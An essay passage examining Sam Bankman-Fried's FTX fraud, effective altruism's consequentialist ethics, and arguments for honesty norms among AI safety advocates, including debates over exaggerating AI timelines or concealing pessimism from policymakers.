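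The comparison works morally as well as legally. The customers had agreed to let FTX hold their money, but nobody had asked them whether they wanted to back Alameda's trades or an AI company. Bankman-Fried decided which gains were worth pursuing with their money, and they bore the risk of losing it.

### The Future Fund

Bankman-Fried came to finance through effective altruism. In 2012 William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, had lunch with him and suggested "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried went to work for the trading firm Jane Street before starting his own businesses. He later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that MacAskill's advice had been helpful, if not literally the best possible.

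In February 2022 he and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, hoping to give away at least $100 million that year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. The fund supported work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety and pandemic prevention. MacAskill advised it without pay. By September it had committed about $160 million. The fund's staff and advisers resigned when FTX failed two months later.

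The fund took AI seriously. In September 2022 it offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its mind, and published the estimates that entrants would need to shift. It put the chance of AGI at 20% by 2043 and 60% by 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, it gave a 15% chance that humanity would lose control of it and either die out or forfeit most of its potential.

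Those odds are easily bad enough to justify spending a lot of money on AI safety. They also imply a much longer timeline than the forecasts that now make people talk of having a year or two left.

### Double or nothing

In an interview recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether a "Benthamite", a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, should be risk-neutral about the welfare of society. A risk-neutral person cares only about the average result of a gamble, however widely the possible results vary. Bankman-Fried said yes, and added that he felt strongly about it.

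Cowen then asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He also asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried accepted the pure hypothetical on the condition that the two Earths didn't affect each other, since otherwise the people on the first might have settled the second anyway. In practice, he said, he would wonder how anyone could know that the odds were as stated. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence", according to the transcript in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022).

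One round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 Earths on average, which is 2% better than not playing. Each further round multiplies that average by 1.02 but roughly halves the chance of having anything left.

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 1 in 29 | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

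After ten rounds the average has risen by 22%, but in 839 cases out of 840 everyone is dead. A risk-neutral player still prefers an eleventh round, because playing it is worth 2% more on average than stopping. The same is true after every round, so no number of rounds is best for him and he never has a reason to stop. As he keeps playing, the chance that anything survives falls towards zero.

Nearly all the value in Bankman-Fried's calculation comes from a good outcome that is possible, as he said, but almost never happens, and the usual result is total loss.

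Expected value works well enough for bets that risk a small part of someone's wealth. A gambler with $100,000 who stakes one dollar at a time on Cowen's odds will make an average of about two cents a bet and is very unlikely to be ruined. Gamblers and investors often use the Kelly criterion, a formula for the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. For a 51% chance of winning at even money, that stake is 2% of the gambler's current wealth. Over 1,000 rounds, betting this way typically turns $100,000 into about $122,000. A gambler who stakes everything each time would almost certainly be bankrupt within the first ten rounds.

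Bankman-Fried knew the Kelly formula and thought it too cautious for him. In a Twitter thread in December 2020, he described a long-odds bet on which someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000 under the formula, and said that he would stake something like $50,000. His reason was that his money was for doing good. Extra spending on oneself brings less benefit as one gets richer, but the millionth malaria net protects a child about as well as the first. He made a similar argument in 2022 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, when asked why he had taken such a risky approach to doing good.

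This argument has some merit when a cause has thousands of donors, because one of them can gamble with his own donations and lose without much effect on the cause. But by 2022 Bankman-Fried was one of the largest funders of work on AI risk, and charities had relied on his grants to hire staff, so his losses hurt them too. The argument also assumes that the donor is gambling with his own money, so it doesn't justify betting customers' savings without their knowledge.

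At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on Earth. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) set that remark beside the original exchange about the hypothetical. Ellison had testified that Bankman-Fried used to say much the same thing at work. He said he would flip a coin that might destroy the world if the other side made it more than twice as good.

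Bankman-Fried has since become more cautious, at least in conversation. According to Shapira's summary in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s P(Doom) REVEALED!*, he said in a prison interview in late 2026 that he would refuse a real version of the bet, because winning might only get humanity somewhere good a little sooner, whereas losing would be permanent. This sound reason to refuse was already available in 2022.

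### Two kinds of consequentialism

Naive consequentialism means choosing by the direct, visible effects of an act and ignoring its effects on trust, precedent and one's own judgment. A naive consequentialist who runs an exchange might take customers' idle deposits because the money could save lives. Sophisticated consequentialists also judge by consequences, but they follow rules such as "don't steal" even when a theft looks beneficial, because following such rules usually has better results than calculating case by case.

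The distinction is older than effective altruism. The philosopher R. M. Hare thought that people should rely on simple moral principles in daily life and save calculation for calm reflection on which principles to have. He assumed, plausibly, that people in a crisis lack information and are inclined to favour themselves.

MacAskill responded on Twitter on 11 November 2022, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, when he wasn't yet certain what had happened. He wrote that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, then Bankman-Fried had abandoned the movement's principles, and that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose reasoning that the ends justify the means. He cited passages in his own *What We Owe the Future* and in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* to show that the movement had said so before, and added that anyone who thought himself the exception was fooling himself. He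 also admitted that he had regarded worries about people misusing the movement's ideas as speculative, and that he had probably been wrong.

Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, warned in *EA Is About Maximization, and Maximization Is Perilous* that maximising one thing means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless you are very confident that you have picked the right thing. Effective altruists disagree about what to maximise and have no reliable way to measure most of the candidates. He thought the movement did well mainly because its members were reasonable people with mixed values who didn't take its central idea to extremes, and he worried about what would happen if some of them did.

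Karnofsky's point is more uncomfortable for the effective altruism movement than MacAskill's. MacAskill described the fraud as a betrayal of the movement's principles, but Karnofsky had said that one of those principles was itself dangerous and that people were safe only as long as they held it in moderation.

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired much of the movement, instead argued in Project Syndicate that effective altruists are right to think the end sometimes justifies the means. The general claim is hard to deny, since surgeons cut people open to cure them, and most people would lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. It doesn't follow that anything justified what happened at FTX. A sophisticated consequentialist can agree with Singer and still think that someone who controls other people's savings should never consider whether the end justifies the means in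 a particular case.

Still, MacAskill's slogan and Singer's can't both be taken literally. Most ends don't justify fraud, but a theory that judges acts by their results can't rule out that some end could.

### Can the movement disown him?

Critics pressed this point. A few months before the collapse, the writer Erik Hoel had argued that effective altruism is utilitarian at its core, and that its members avoid the theory's ugly implications only by diluting it. On this view, Bankman-Fried applied the theory undiluted. If good consequences are what matter, and a fraud would have good enough consequences, a utilitarian who condemns it must either be inconsistent or be objecting only that it might fail.

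The most direct answer is that effective altruism doesn't require utilitarianism. Many members think it important to give to the charities that save the most lives, and also think that stealing is wrong whatever the money pays for. But utilitarians have always been heavily represented among the movement's founders and donors, and the critics were asking what those people could consistently say.

They can say that the fraud was wrong by their own standards. It took around $11 billion from customers, investors and lenders, left charities with grants they might have to return, and damaged the reputation of every cause Bankman-Fried had supported. A utilitarian could have foreseen much of this. The critics can accept all of it and reply that it condemns only frauds that people discover. It would not condemn FTX's fraud, they can argue, if the company's investments had risen a year earlier and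 covered the shortfall before anyone noticed it.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick accepted that, on utilitarian principles, it could be right to do in secret something that it would be wrong to recommend in public. Singer defended him in a 2010 paper with Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, so the critics are addressing a view that utilitarians have actually held. A utilitarian who publicly praises honesty might, in principle, be doing so because it is useful for other people to believe in it, and she can't settle the matter by assuring them otherwise.

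Followers of Hare can reasonably reply that a person can't adopt a rule for most cases and keep a private list of exceptions without turning the rule into a calculation. Someone with the disposition not to steal doesn't check each time whether she would get away with it. This reply works for people who have that disposition, but less well for those who regard the rule as a useful fiction and think they have seen through it.

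Bankman-Fried seems to have been one of them. Ellison testified that he called himself a utilitarian and didn't think utilitarians could justify rules against lying and stealing. The only rule he thought mattered was to do whatever would produce the most utility. She said that over time this had made her more willing to lie and steal. If her account is accurate, he knew the utilitarian arguments for such rules and rejected them.

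Ellison's testimony supports both MacAskill's claim that Bankman-Fried had departed from what the movement taught and the critics' claim that a clever person could start from the movement's ideas and depart from them as he did. She had pleaded guilty and was hoping for a lighter sentence, which is a reason for some caution, but her account agrees with what Bankman-Fried told Cowen in public.

Many effective altruists instead give real weight to the possibility that theft is wrong in itself, because they aren't sure which moral theory is true. MacAskill has spent much of his academic career studying how to act under this kind of uncertainty. This approach gives them a reason not to steal that doesn't depend on the chance of being caught, though preventing a large enough disaster could still outweigh that reason unless they treat the rule against theft as absolute.

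### Did fear of AI play a part?

Bankman-Fried's case is an example of the argument from imminent catastrophe only if he thought that AI was about to cause a disaster and that the fraud would help stop it. The evidence that he thought this is weak.

An AI deadline does not appear as Bankman-Fried's motive in the testimony described above or in the judges' reported findings. Prosecutors said that he took customers' money to plug losses at Alameda. The appeal judges wrote that he had used FTX as "his own personal piggy bank" for real estate, political contributions and investments. The timing also doesn't suggest that he was rushing to prevent an AI disaster. Alameda got its special privileges in 2019, well before the Future Fund existed, and it drew most heavily on customers' deposits when its lenders wanted their money back.

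Bankman-Fried's statements before the collapse show that he was willing to gamble for altruistic reasons, but not that he thought time was short. He told Cowen and 80,000 Hours that people who want to do good should accept large risks, which would apply equally to work on malaria or factory farming. The Future Fund's estimates for AGI don't show that he thought time was short either. The fund did want to spend quickly, but on other causes as well as AI.

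The best evidence on the other side is Bankman-Fried's investment in Anthropic. In April 2022 he led a $500 million funding round, and he told The Economist this October that the company had stood out because it "took seriously the duty to have a positive impact". Concern about AI may therefore have influenced where some of the money went. But he also called the company promising, which is an ordinary reason to invest, and he was describing a four-year-old decision from prison while asking for a pardon.

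Even if all of the $160 million in Future Fund commitments and the $500 million for Anthropic had come from customers and gone towards AI safety, the total would be about 6% of the $11 billion shortfall. That would be an odd way for Bankman-Fried to divide the money if he had committed the fraud to save the world from AI, though it doesn't prove what his motives were.

Bankman-Fried's estimate of the danger is no more informative, because he gave it four years after the collapse and much about AI had changed in between. He now puts the chance that AI destroys humanity at about 25%, or between 20% and 60% depending on what counts as a catastrophe, according to Mint's *Sam Bankman-Fried says AI has 25% chance of destroying humanity*.

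Bankman-Fried has never claimed that he had to defraud people for the greater good. He maintains that he is innocent and that FTX was a legitimate business that suffered a run. In messages to the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper a few days after the bankruptcy, he seemed to agree that much of his talk about ethics had been a front, although he later said he had been referring to corporate public relations.

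Everything else is inference. Nate Silver, who interviewed Bankman-Fried for a book on gamblers and risk-takers, told Fortune (2024) that he combined being "terrible at risk assessment" with a willingness to gamble everything. This fits Kaplan's remark about a bad bet on getting caught. MacAskill came to doubt that there had been a calculation at all. In a 2024 reflection, he cited research by Eugene Soltes, who had interviewed dozens of white-collar criminals and found that few had carefully weighed costs against benefits. They had mostly followed their intuitions and thought little about the people they were harming.

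MacAskill has an obvious interest in that explanation, since it clears his philosophy of most of the blame, but it is plausible for a firm that kept such poor records. The general attitude may have mattered even without any calculation. A man who has told himself for years that large risks are admirable, and that rules against lying are for people who can't work out the consequences, may not stop to think when he needs $8 billion. Greed and carelessness may also have played a part. None of these explanations requires a belief that AI would arrive soon.

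### What effective altruists changed

Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, agreed in late 2023 to pay the FTX estate about $26.8 million, the amount it had received from FTX sources in 2022. It hired a law firm to investigate its links to Bankman-Fried, and reported that the lawyers had found no evidence that its staff or trustees knew of the fraud. MacAskill left its British board. Effective Ventures also began turning its projects into independent organisations, so that a scandal at one would be less likely to bring down the others.

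These changes dealt with money and legal liability, but did less to explain why influential people had trusted Bankman-Fried. *Time* reported in March 2023 that several of Alameda's early leaders had left in 2018 after clashing with him over his conduct and management, and that some had warned prominent effective altruists about him. Knowing that someone is careless and dishonest in business doesn't mean knowing that he will commit fraud, but it is a good reason not to make him the public face of a movement.

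In 2024, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why nobody had carried out and published a broader investigation. The lawyers had looked into whether people at one charity knew about a crime. Bensinger wanted to know what the movement's leaders had heard about Bankman-Fried's character, whom they had told, and why the warnings had made so little difference.

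## Integrity norms and deception for a good cause

An integrity norm is a commitment to honesty, promise-keeping and cooperation that people keep even when breaking it looks useful. One of the two main arguments for it is that sincere, intelligent people might be very bad at spotting real exceptions, for reasons Yudkowsky explained 14 years before FTX failed. When FTX failed, MacAskill wrote that anyone who thought they were the exception to the rule against fraud was fooling themselves. The other argument is that people who drop the commitment when it suits them lose the trust they need to do any good. Hardly anyone who works on AI risk proposes to steal customers' money, so both arguments matter mostly for smaller temptations, such as publicly predicting an earlier catastrophe than one expects or understating one's fears to a legislator.

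### Corrupted hardware

Revolutionaries often believe they are better than the rulers they want to replace, then turn out much the same. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that this can happen without their planning it. People may have inherited both a sincere intention to rule for everyone's benefit and a tendency to abandon it once in power, from ancestors who did the same. He called this running on "corrupted hardware".

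If Yudkowsky is right, a person's feeling that breaking the rules would benefit everyone is weak evidence that it would. She can't correct for the bias by looking inward, because the biased conclusion looks true to her. He therefore proposed a rule that sounds contradictory: for the good of the tribe, don't cheat to seize power even when that would benefit the tribe. He deliberately didn't limit the rule to acts that only *seem* beneficial, because people would answer that theirs really are.

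This is a form of sophisticated consequentialism that justifies the rule by human bias. Yudkowsky imagined creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate how much they harm others by helping themselves. They would need the opposite rule, or they would all die because they refused to breathe someone else's oxygen.

The evolutionary story is speculative, and one early reader complained that Yudkowsky hadn't shown the powerful to be more corrupt than anyone else. But the argument depends only on the safer claim that people judge a breach more kindly when they stand to gain from it. They can gain access or self-regard as well as money. An adviser who softens her views keeps her access to ministers, and a man who expects the world to end may like to think of himself as its saviour.

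Yudkowsky's companion essay, *Ethical Injunctions*, gives a second reason for distrust. Some kinds of act, which he called "black swan bets", usually turn out fine but occasionally go disastrously wrong for reasons the person never considered. Careful calculation doesn't help much with them, because it leaves out those reasons. He defined an "ethical injunction" as a rule against doing something even when it seems to be the right thing to do. Such a rule can have real exceptions, but nobody can tell beforehand which cases they are.

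Yudkowsky tested the idea on a hard case from the Second World War. Knut Haukelid and three other saboteurs boarded a Norwegian ferry to sink a shipment of heavy water, which Germany needed for its nuclear research. A watchman found them and agreed to say nothing when Haukelid told him they were escaping the Gestapo. Haukelid thought about warning the man, decided it might endanger the mission, and shook his hand. The ferry sank and 18 people died. Yudkowsky thought Germany very likely wouldn't have got the bomb anyway, but he couldn't criticize what Haukelid did.

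That is a large concession, since one of Yudkowsky's examples of an injunction was never to murder an innocent person who has helped you. He wrote that he couldn't endorse injunctions that hold in every possible state of knowledge. Haukelid knew what the ferry was carrying and that sinking it would destroy the cargo. Someone who deceives the public to prevent an AI catastrophe has no comparable knowledge of what the deception will achieve.

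### How many exceptions are real?

People with fairly good judgment can still be wrong about nearly all the exceptions they think they have found. Suppose, for illustration, that they face 1,000 temptations to break a serious rule for a good cause. In 10 cases, breaking the rule would do more good than harm overall, and they recognise 9 of these. In the other 990 it wouldn't, but they wrongly judge 10% of them, or 99, to be justified. They therefore think they have found 108 exceptions, of which only 9, or 8.3%, are real.

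These people judge 90% of cases correctly, whether or not the exception is real. Yet 11 out of 12 of their decisions to break the rule are wrong, because real exceptions are so rare that even a modest error rate among the other cases produces more false exceptions than real ones. If 100 of the 1,000 temptations were justified instead of 10, half of the apparent exceptions would be real. So to trust her own judgement, a person has to believe either that good reasons for breaking the rule are common or that she hardly ever sees one where there is none. With only 10 real exceptions, she would have to misjudge fewer than 1 in 100 of the other cases for most of the exceptions she found to be real.

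A deadline probably makes false alarms more frequent, because frightened people want to act and have less time to check. If the pressure doubles the number of false alarms from 99 to 198, only 9 of 207 apparent exceptions (4.3%) are real.

Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that a person can redo the calculation with her own bias and the risk of unforeseen disasters included, and break the rule if it still looks worth breaking. He asked why anyone should think that reasoning about one's own reasoning is immune to the same corruption. Suppose that when she reviews her own decisions, with the same motives, she approves 90% of the cases she approved the first time, whether or not they are real. The proportion of false alarms among the cases she approves stays the same. If she and a second person each mistake 10% of false alarms for real cases, but do so independently, the second person's review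 removes 90% of the false alarms she approved.

| Who judges | Real exceptions approved | False alarms approved | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 9 | 99 | 8.3% |
| One person under pressure | 9 | 198 | 4.3% |
| The same person, twice | 8.1 | 89.1 | 8.3% |
| Two people with independent errors | 8.1 | 9.9 | 45% |

A third independent judge would raise the share to 88%. But a person planning to deceive the public can rarely get independent opinions. She can't consult the people she means to deceive, and the friends she can safely tell probably share her forecasts, her goals and her reasons for wanting the plan to work.

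Yudkowsky also noticed that people who rethink their ethics nearly always end up more lenient. He had made his own rules stricter than the ones he grew up with, and thought a more complicated world might well call for stricter rules. His observation is based only on people who happened to approach him, but it suggests a useful check, which is to ask whether someone's corrections all run in the direction she would like. If they do, she probably isn't just correcting errors.

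### When 8% looks like enough

A person who believes humanity's survival is at stake may accept all of this and break the rule anyway. An 8% chance of preventing extinction would be worth a great deal. Suppose each of the 9 real exceptions cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and each of the 99 mistakes does direct harm as bad as a thousand deaths. With 8 billion people alive, the real exceptions save 72 million lives in expectation, and the mistakes do direct harm as bad as 99,000 deaths. On those figures, people should break the rule every time it looks justified.

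But the figures leave out the chance that a mistake makes the catastrophe more likely. There are 11 mistakes for every real exception, so the mistakes cancel the whole benefit if each one raises the risk by about 0.009 percentage points on average, which is one-eleventh of the amount by which a real exception lowers it. If pressure has doubled the number of false alarms, an average increase half that size is enough.

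Higher stakes multiply both the benefits and the damage, so the objection works only for acts that can prevent a catastrophe but can't contribute to one. Perhaps there are such acts, but a deception big enough to change what governments do about AI is unlikely to be one.

### What other people would do if they knew

None of this would trouble someone whose judgement really was excellent, but she would still need other people to believe her. The argument from trust starts from that need. In *Taking integrity literally*, Hoffman noted that simple consequentialist reasoning often seems to recommend deceiving others for the greater good. He was responding to *Integrity for consequentialists*, in which Christiano (2016) proposed a way of judging actions by their results that mostly avoids recommending such deception.

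Christiano picks the option whose consequences he likes best, but he pretends that choosing it would make everyone know he is the kind of person who would. If he is thinking of breaking a promise to you, he considers the harm that would have followed if you had known all along that he would break it in these circumstances. If he is thinking of passing on your secret, he considers the harm that would have followed if you had never told him. By this test, Bankman-Fried should have asked whether customers would have put their savings into an exchange that they knew would lend the money to Alameda, regardless of how likely he was to get caught.

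The test seems to require a choice to affect the past, which is impossible. Christiano answers that people already base their expectations of him on his past behavior, the behavior of similar people, his reputation, and their attempts to read his character. Nearly all of these give him a reason to act as he would want people to expect.

Secrecy weakens those reasons less than one might think. Suppose Alice has either a 50% or a 5% chance of noticing if Bob cheats her. To deter him equally in both cases, she has to make the penalty ten times as large when her chance is 5%, since 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 × 10. She also sees far fewer examples of how people behave when they probably won't get caught, so each one she does see changes her opinion more. Someone who cheats because he is unlikely to be caught should therefore expect a much worse reaction if he is.

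This reasoning fails if discovery is impossible. Christiano would still have a reason to be honest, because he considers both what his choice causes and what it implies about the choices of people who think like him. Many philosophers and economists would consider only what it causes, so a perfectly secret lie remains tempting to them. Christiano replied that such cases are extremely rare, because the lie would have to be safe from every kind of discovery, including guesses by people who know the liar well.

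In Christiano's version of integrity, a promise is a weighty consideration but not an unbreakable rule. He says he will probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself reveal something he wants to keep private. He thinks that people who swear never to break their word mostly avoid giving it, and that an ally bound only by the literal terms of his promises isn't much use.

One person's dishonesty also harms people who had no part in it. In *Considering Considerateness*, a 2017 paper for effective altruists, Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt argued that people in a community doing important work have extra reasons to treat others well. A member who misleads people damages her own reputation, makes members trust one another less, and gives the community a bad name with outsiders. If the community is prominent, she may also lower the standard of honesty in society.

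Schubert and colleagues, writing five years before FTX collapsed, gave the example of a charity that could raise more money by showing donors only the favourable evidence. They thought that effective altruists should go well beyond avoiding falsehoods and clearly state important arguments against their own views. People already associate consequentialists with callous rule-breaking, so a scandal would confirm a stereotype and discredit both the people involved and the idea of doing good by weighing outcomes.

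Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in his 2022 post about dying with dignity. In the fourth question, an imagined reader asks why he shouldn't lie to keep everyone calm, so that his side has plenty of resources if an unexpected hope appears. Yudkowsky answered that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and they couldn't coordinate with others or among themselves. If the hope appeared, they would have to undo all their deceptions at once and persuade the people they had deceived to act together.

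Suppose that companies are about to release 100 AI models, 10 of them dangerous. Honest researchers warn about all 10 and, by mistake, about 5 of the safe ones, so a model they warn about has a 67% chance of being dangerous. If they also warn about 45 more safe models because they think the public is too complacent, that chance falls to 17%. If they warn about every model, it falls to 10%, the same as with no warnings. Each extra warning might have seemed useful when someone issued it, but together they leave the public with no reason to listen.

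Yudkowsky didn't expect this argument to reach everybody. He thought that some people, when someone suggests robbing a bank to help the poor, immediately count insurance costs, arrests and what would happen if everyone did it among the consequences. Others notice only that the poor would have more money, and he thought they should stop calculating expected utility altogether.

### Stating a falsehood

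People used to tell Yudkowsky that he should lie about the intelligence explosion to win more support. He said they had no idea of the risks. A liar has to protect the lie from every fact that might expose it and every method people use to find facts, which usually leads to more lies. The liar also gives up what Yudkowsky called "the last defense you have against yourself".

An advocate who exaggerated misbehaviour in a laboratory test into an attempted killing would need the engineers who ran the test to keep quiet. She would have to explain away the published results and hope no other laboratory repeated the experiment. She would also find it harder to support the independent testing she presumably wants, because good testers would expose her.

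A reader of *A dissent on honesty* asked whether people should use the payoffs to work out the best amount of lying, which might be more than most people do now. The reply was that a community trying to work out the truth together, and to tell others the truth about AI risk, has obvious reasons to lean towards honesty. That seems especially right for AI safety researchers, because most people can't check their claims about what goes on inside a model and have to judge those claims largely by the researchers' reputation.

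Christiano's test also explains why people who would lie to a murderer about where a friend is hiding don't lose others' trust, because almost everyone is glad to have friends who would do that. But hardly anyone would welcome learning that AI safety researchers lie to legislatures whenever they think the stakes are high enough, and legislators would stop consulting them.

### Exaggerating how near the danger is

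A predicted date is easier to exaggerate than a past event because nobody can yet prove it wrong. Someone who privately gives a 30% chance that AGI will arrive by 2028 can tell people "we may have only two years" without saying anything false, but his audience will probably think he means something closer to 90%.

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, argued that something similar was happening across the field without anyone having to plan it. She called belief in short AI timelines a scam, sustained by pressures that reward people for saying AGI is near. She didn't think the people involved had to know they were misleading anyone. In the discussion that followed, she wrote that Bernie Madoff ran a pyramid scheme regardless of how conscious he was of lying. Another participant pointed out that nonprofits and universities had a motive too, since a technology with great promise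 and great dangers is good advertising for people who advise on it.

The blogger Scott Alexander objected to calling something a "scam" when it might be honest reporting of biased reasoning, and thought Taylor could have written an equally persuasive essay about bias towards long timelines. Others agreed that AI researchers were under pressure to favor long timelines, since they had seen funding disappear after earlier hype and thought caution more respectable. Hinton and Hassabis were both saying in 2018 that AGI was nowhere close.

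Events since then have weakened the idea that short timelines were mainly hype. One participant returned to the discussion six years later to admit having been far too pessimistic about AI's practical effects, and wrote that the "boosters" had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives. This doesn't show that the incentives were harmless, since a biased forecaster can turn out to be right. Taylor's argument still gives a reason to check forecasts most carefully when the forecaster gains from them.

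*AI 2027* raised a milder version of the same worry. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks, and a critic who examined the code behind its timelines suspected that it had spread because of its gripping story and apparently rigorous research. He thought that nobody should base decisions on a model without a strong theoretical justification or a good record on existing data. One of the forecasters replied that the model was imperfect but the least bad one available. Publishing a shaky estimate isn't dishonest if the forecasters say that it is shaky, but leaving out their doubts to help the story spread would be.

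An advocate who exaggerates how soon dangerous AI will arrive by naming a date also sets a time when people will find out. By Lifland and colleagues' figures, anyone who says AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 has at least a 35% chance of being publicly wrong in January 2028. If the prediction fails, people who ignored the warning will feel vindicated, even if the danger is only a year further off.

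Advocates may not need to predict when AGI will arrive. Holly Elmore, writing as the leader of PauseAI US, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that most changes in the forecasts make no difference to someone with a strong plan. A plan that depends on every small update, she wrote, is probably too delicate to be worth working on. She favoured a pause until development was safe, which makes sense whether AGI is two years away or ten.

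### Hiding pessimism to keep influence

Many people who work on AI policy face the opposite temptation, which is to sound less worried than they are. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Leahy and Gabe, of the AI company Conjecture, wrote that they kept meeting safety researchers, investors and politicians who thought that stopping progress towards AGI would be best but was infeasible. These people therefore asked for something more modest, and kept quiet about their preference for stopping so that others would take them seriously.

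Leahy and Gabe called this lying, which they defined as hiding your beliefs in ways that predictably lead others to believe something false, even if every sentence is true. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company keeps building more capable models but promises to test them and to hold back if its safeguards aren't good enough. They thought many people who publicly praised these policies privately believed a saner world would have stopped already. Because of that silence, Leahy and Gabe said, others kept telling them they were a small minority, and companies used the apparent consensus against them.

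They accused Christiano by name of the "loudest silence". He replied that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often pointed out that the risk would be lower if people could agree to build AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. By 2026 he was calling for a pause.

Another respondent thought that the essay had misread what people believed. He offered rough figures of his own:

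| Policy | His estimate of the chance of doom |
|---|---|
| His overall estimate | 35% |
| An executive order in 2024 pausing the training of larger models | 25% |
| A well-designed regulator with legal powers | 5% |
| A strong international pause of ten years or more, covering chips as well | 3% |

Someone with these estimates can sincerely prefer a good regulator to a simple pause, and isn't concealing anything by campaigning for the regulator. The respondent also compared the people under attack to campaigners who seek partial cuts in nuclear weapons without adding each time that world peace would be better. But he agreed that it is "sketchy" to avoid saying true things in order to look respectable and gain power.

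A third respondent, who had talked to people in policy jobs while evaluating grants, said many of them argued for regulation by saying that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They believed this, but they worried more about AI taking over and said less about it because it sounded strange. He didn't consider this lying, but he thought it would be if someone asked them directly about a takeover and they made the risk sound smaller than they believed it was.

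That line is a reasonable minimum, but it permits some harmful omissions. A legislator who thinks the main danger is terrorists using a public chatbot may write a law about public release. That law could still let a company run a far more capable model inside its own offices, where an AI takeover might begin. She never asked about a takeover because nobody had told her it was a risk. By Christiano's test, the adviser should consider whether she would still have relied on him if she had known what he was leaving out. His silence did little harm if she would have written the same law anyway, but if she would have written a different one, he misled her about what she most needed to know.

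The fallibility argument is especially strong here because an adviser who stays quiet keeps his job, his invitations and his reputation for good sense. He can tell himself that he is saving his influence for a more important moment, and he may keep putting that moment off. Leahy and Gabe called this "lying for personal gain". The charge was unfair to some of their targets, who had stated their views, and it assumes motives that an outsider can't see. But an adviser's good intentions don't refute it, since Yudkowsky's point was that self-serving people often have good intentions.

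*On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of the two, was more forgiving. It accepted that everyone lies sometimes, and allowed lies to protect a friend's life or one's own privacy. People can also mislead others in good faith, by repeating their group's stock answers to awkward questions without knowing how the group arrived at them. But the follow-up called for extremely high standards for claims about human extinction, because people can't coordinate to stop a race if they don't know how many of the racers are afraid of it.

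Yudkowsky's 2022 post is a small example of how hard such standards are to keep. He published it on 1 April and argued in it that good people mustn't lie. A few paragraphs later, in the last exchange, an imagined reader asks whether it is all an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers, "Why, of course!" and then advises the reader to decide by working out what is true. He wanted to leave an easy way out for people who couldn't bear the news. Most readers could see what he was doing, but by Leahy and Gabe's definition he lied to anyone who took the post as a joke.

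### Staying silent about hazardous information

Withholding information sometimes protects people. If a researcher has worked out how to make AI systems much more capable, or how a terrorist could misuse one, publishing the details may bring disaster closer. Taylor had argued that questions about AI strategy should mostly be open to public discussion, and her critics raised this danger as an objection. They compared such researchers to physicists in the 1930s who thought that nuclear weapons might be possible and had good reason not to say so.

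Secrecy makes it very hard for anyone else to judge whether the secret is worth keeping. One critic imagined a researcher, Alice, who believes that a topic is dangerous for reasons that are also dangerous to share. She can't defend her silence without breaking it, so outsiders have to decide whether to trust her without hearing her reasons. They can't distinguish her from someone who is hiding a weak argument. Alice may not know whether her argument is weak either, because nobody can correct a belief she can't discuss.

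Alice can reduce the problem by saying openly that she is withholding something. Another participant suggested that a forecaster could publish her full range of dates and say roughly how much of her reasoning was private. This wouldn't mislead readers about her conclusion, though they would still have to take part of it on trust. She could also show the private part to someone who doesn't share her views, to get the independent second opinion that a secret rule-breaker usually lacks.

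A false explanation can be more dangerous than an open refusal to explain. The United States justified the Space Shuttle as a way to save money, but the figures plainly didn't support this. According to one participant, Soviet officials assumed the Americans had a secret use for it, and built their own copy to be ready. A researcher who gives a bad public reason for avoiding a line of work may likewise lead a rival to wonder what the real reason is.

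Christiano's exception for questions that one can't refuse to answer without revealing the answer is a difficult case. If a journalist asks whether a particular method works, and the researcher normally answers such questions, "no comment" means yes. A researcher who decides in advance never to discuss methods of that kind, including ones that fail, can refuse without revealing anything or lying. This takes some foresight and requires silence about some harmless things too.

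Promises of secrecy raise the question of when to break them. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a murderer confesses to a priest because he expects the priest to keep quiet. If priests made an exception for murder, murderers wouldn't confess, and priests would have no confessions of murder to report. Similarly, a company lets outside evaluators study its unreleased models because it expects them to protect its secrets. Evaluators who leaked whenever they privately judged the danger great enough would soon lose their access. But they can ask the company to agree beforehand that they will tell the government about certain dangers. They can then report those dangers without betraying the company's trust.

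### Does honesty expire when the end is near?

These arguments mostly recommend honesty because of its results, so one could object that people should give it up once there is too little time for those results to arrive. Schubert and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that considerate behaviour matters relatively less if one thinks it urgent to have a large effect in the next few years, although a short horizon only shrinks the benefits of such behaviour and doesn't turn them into harms.

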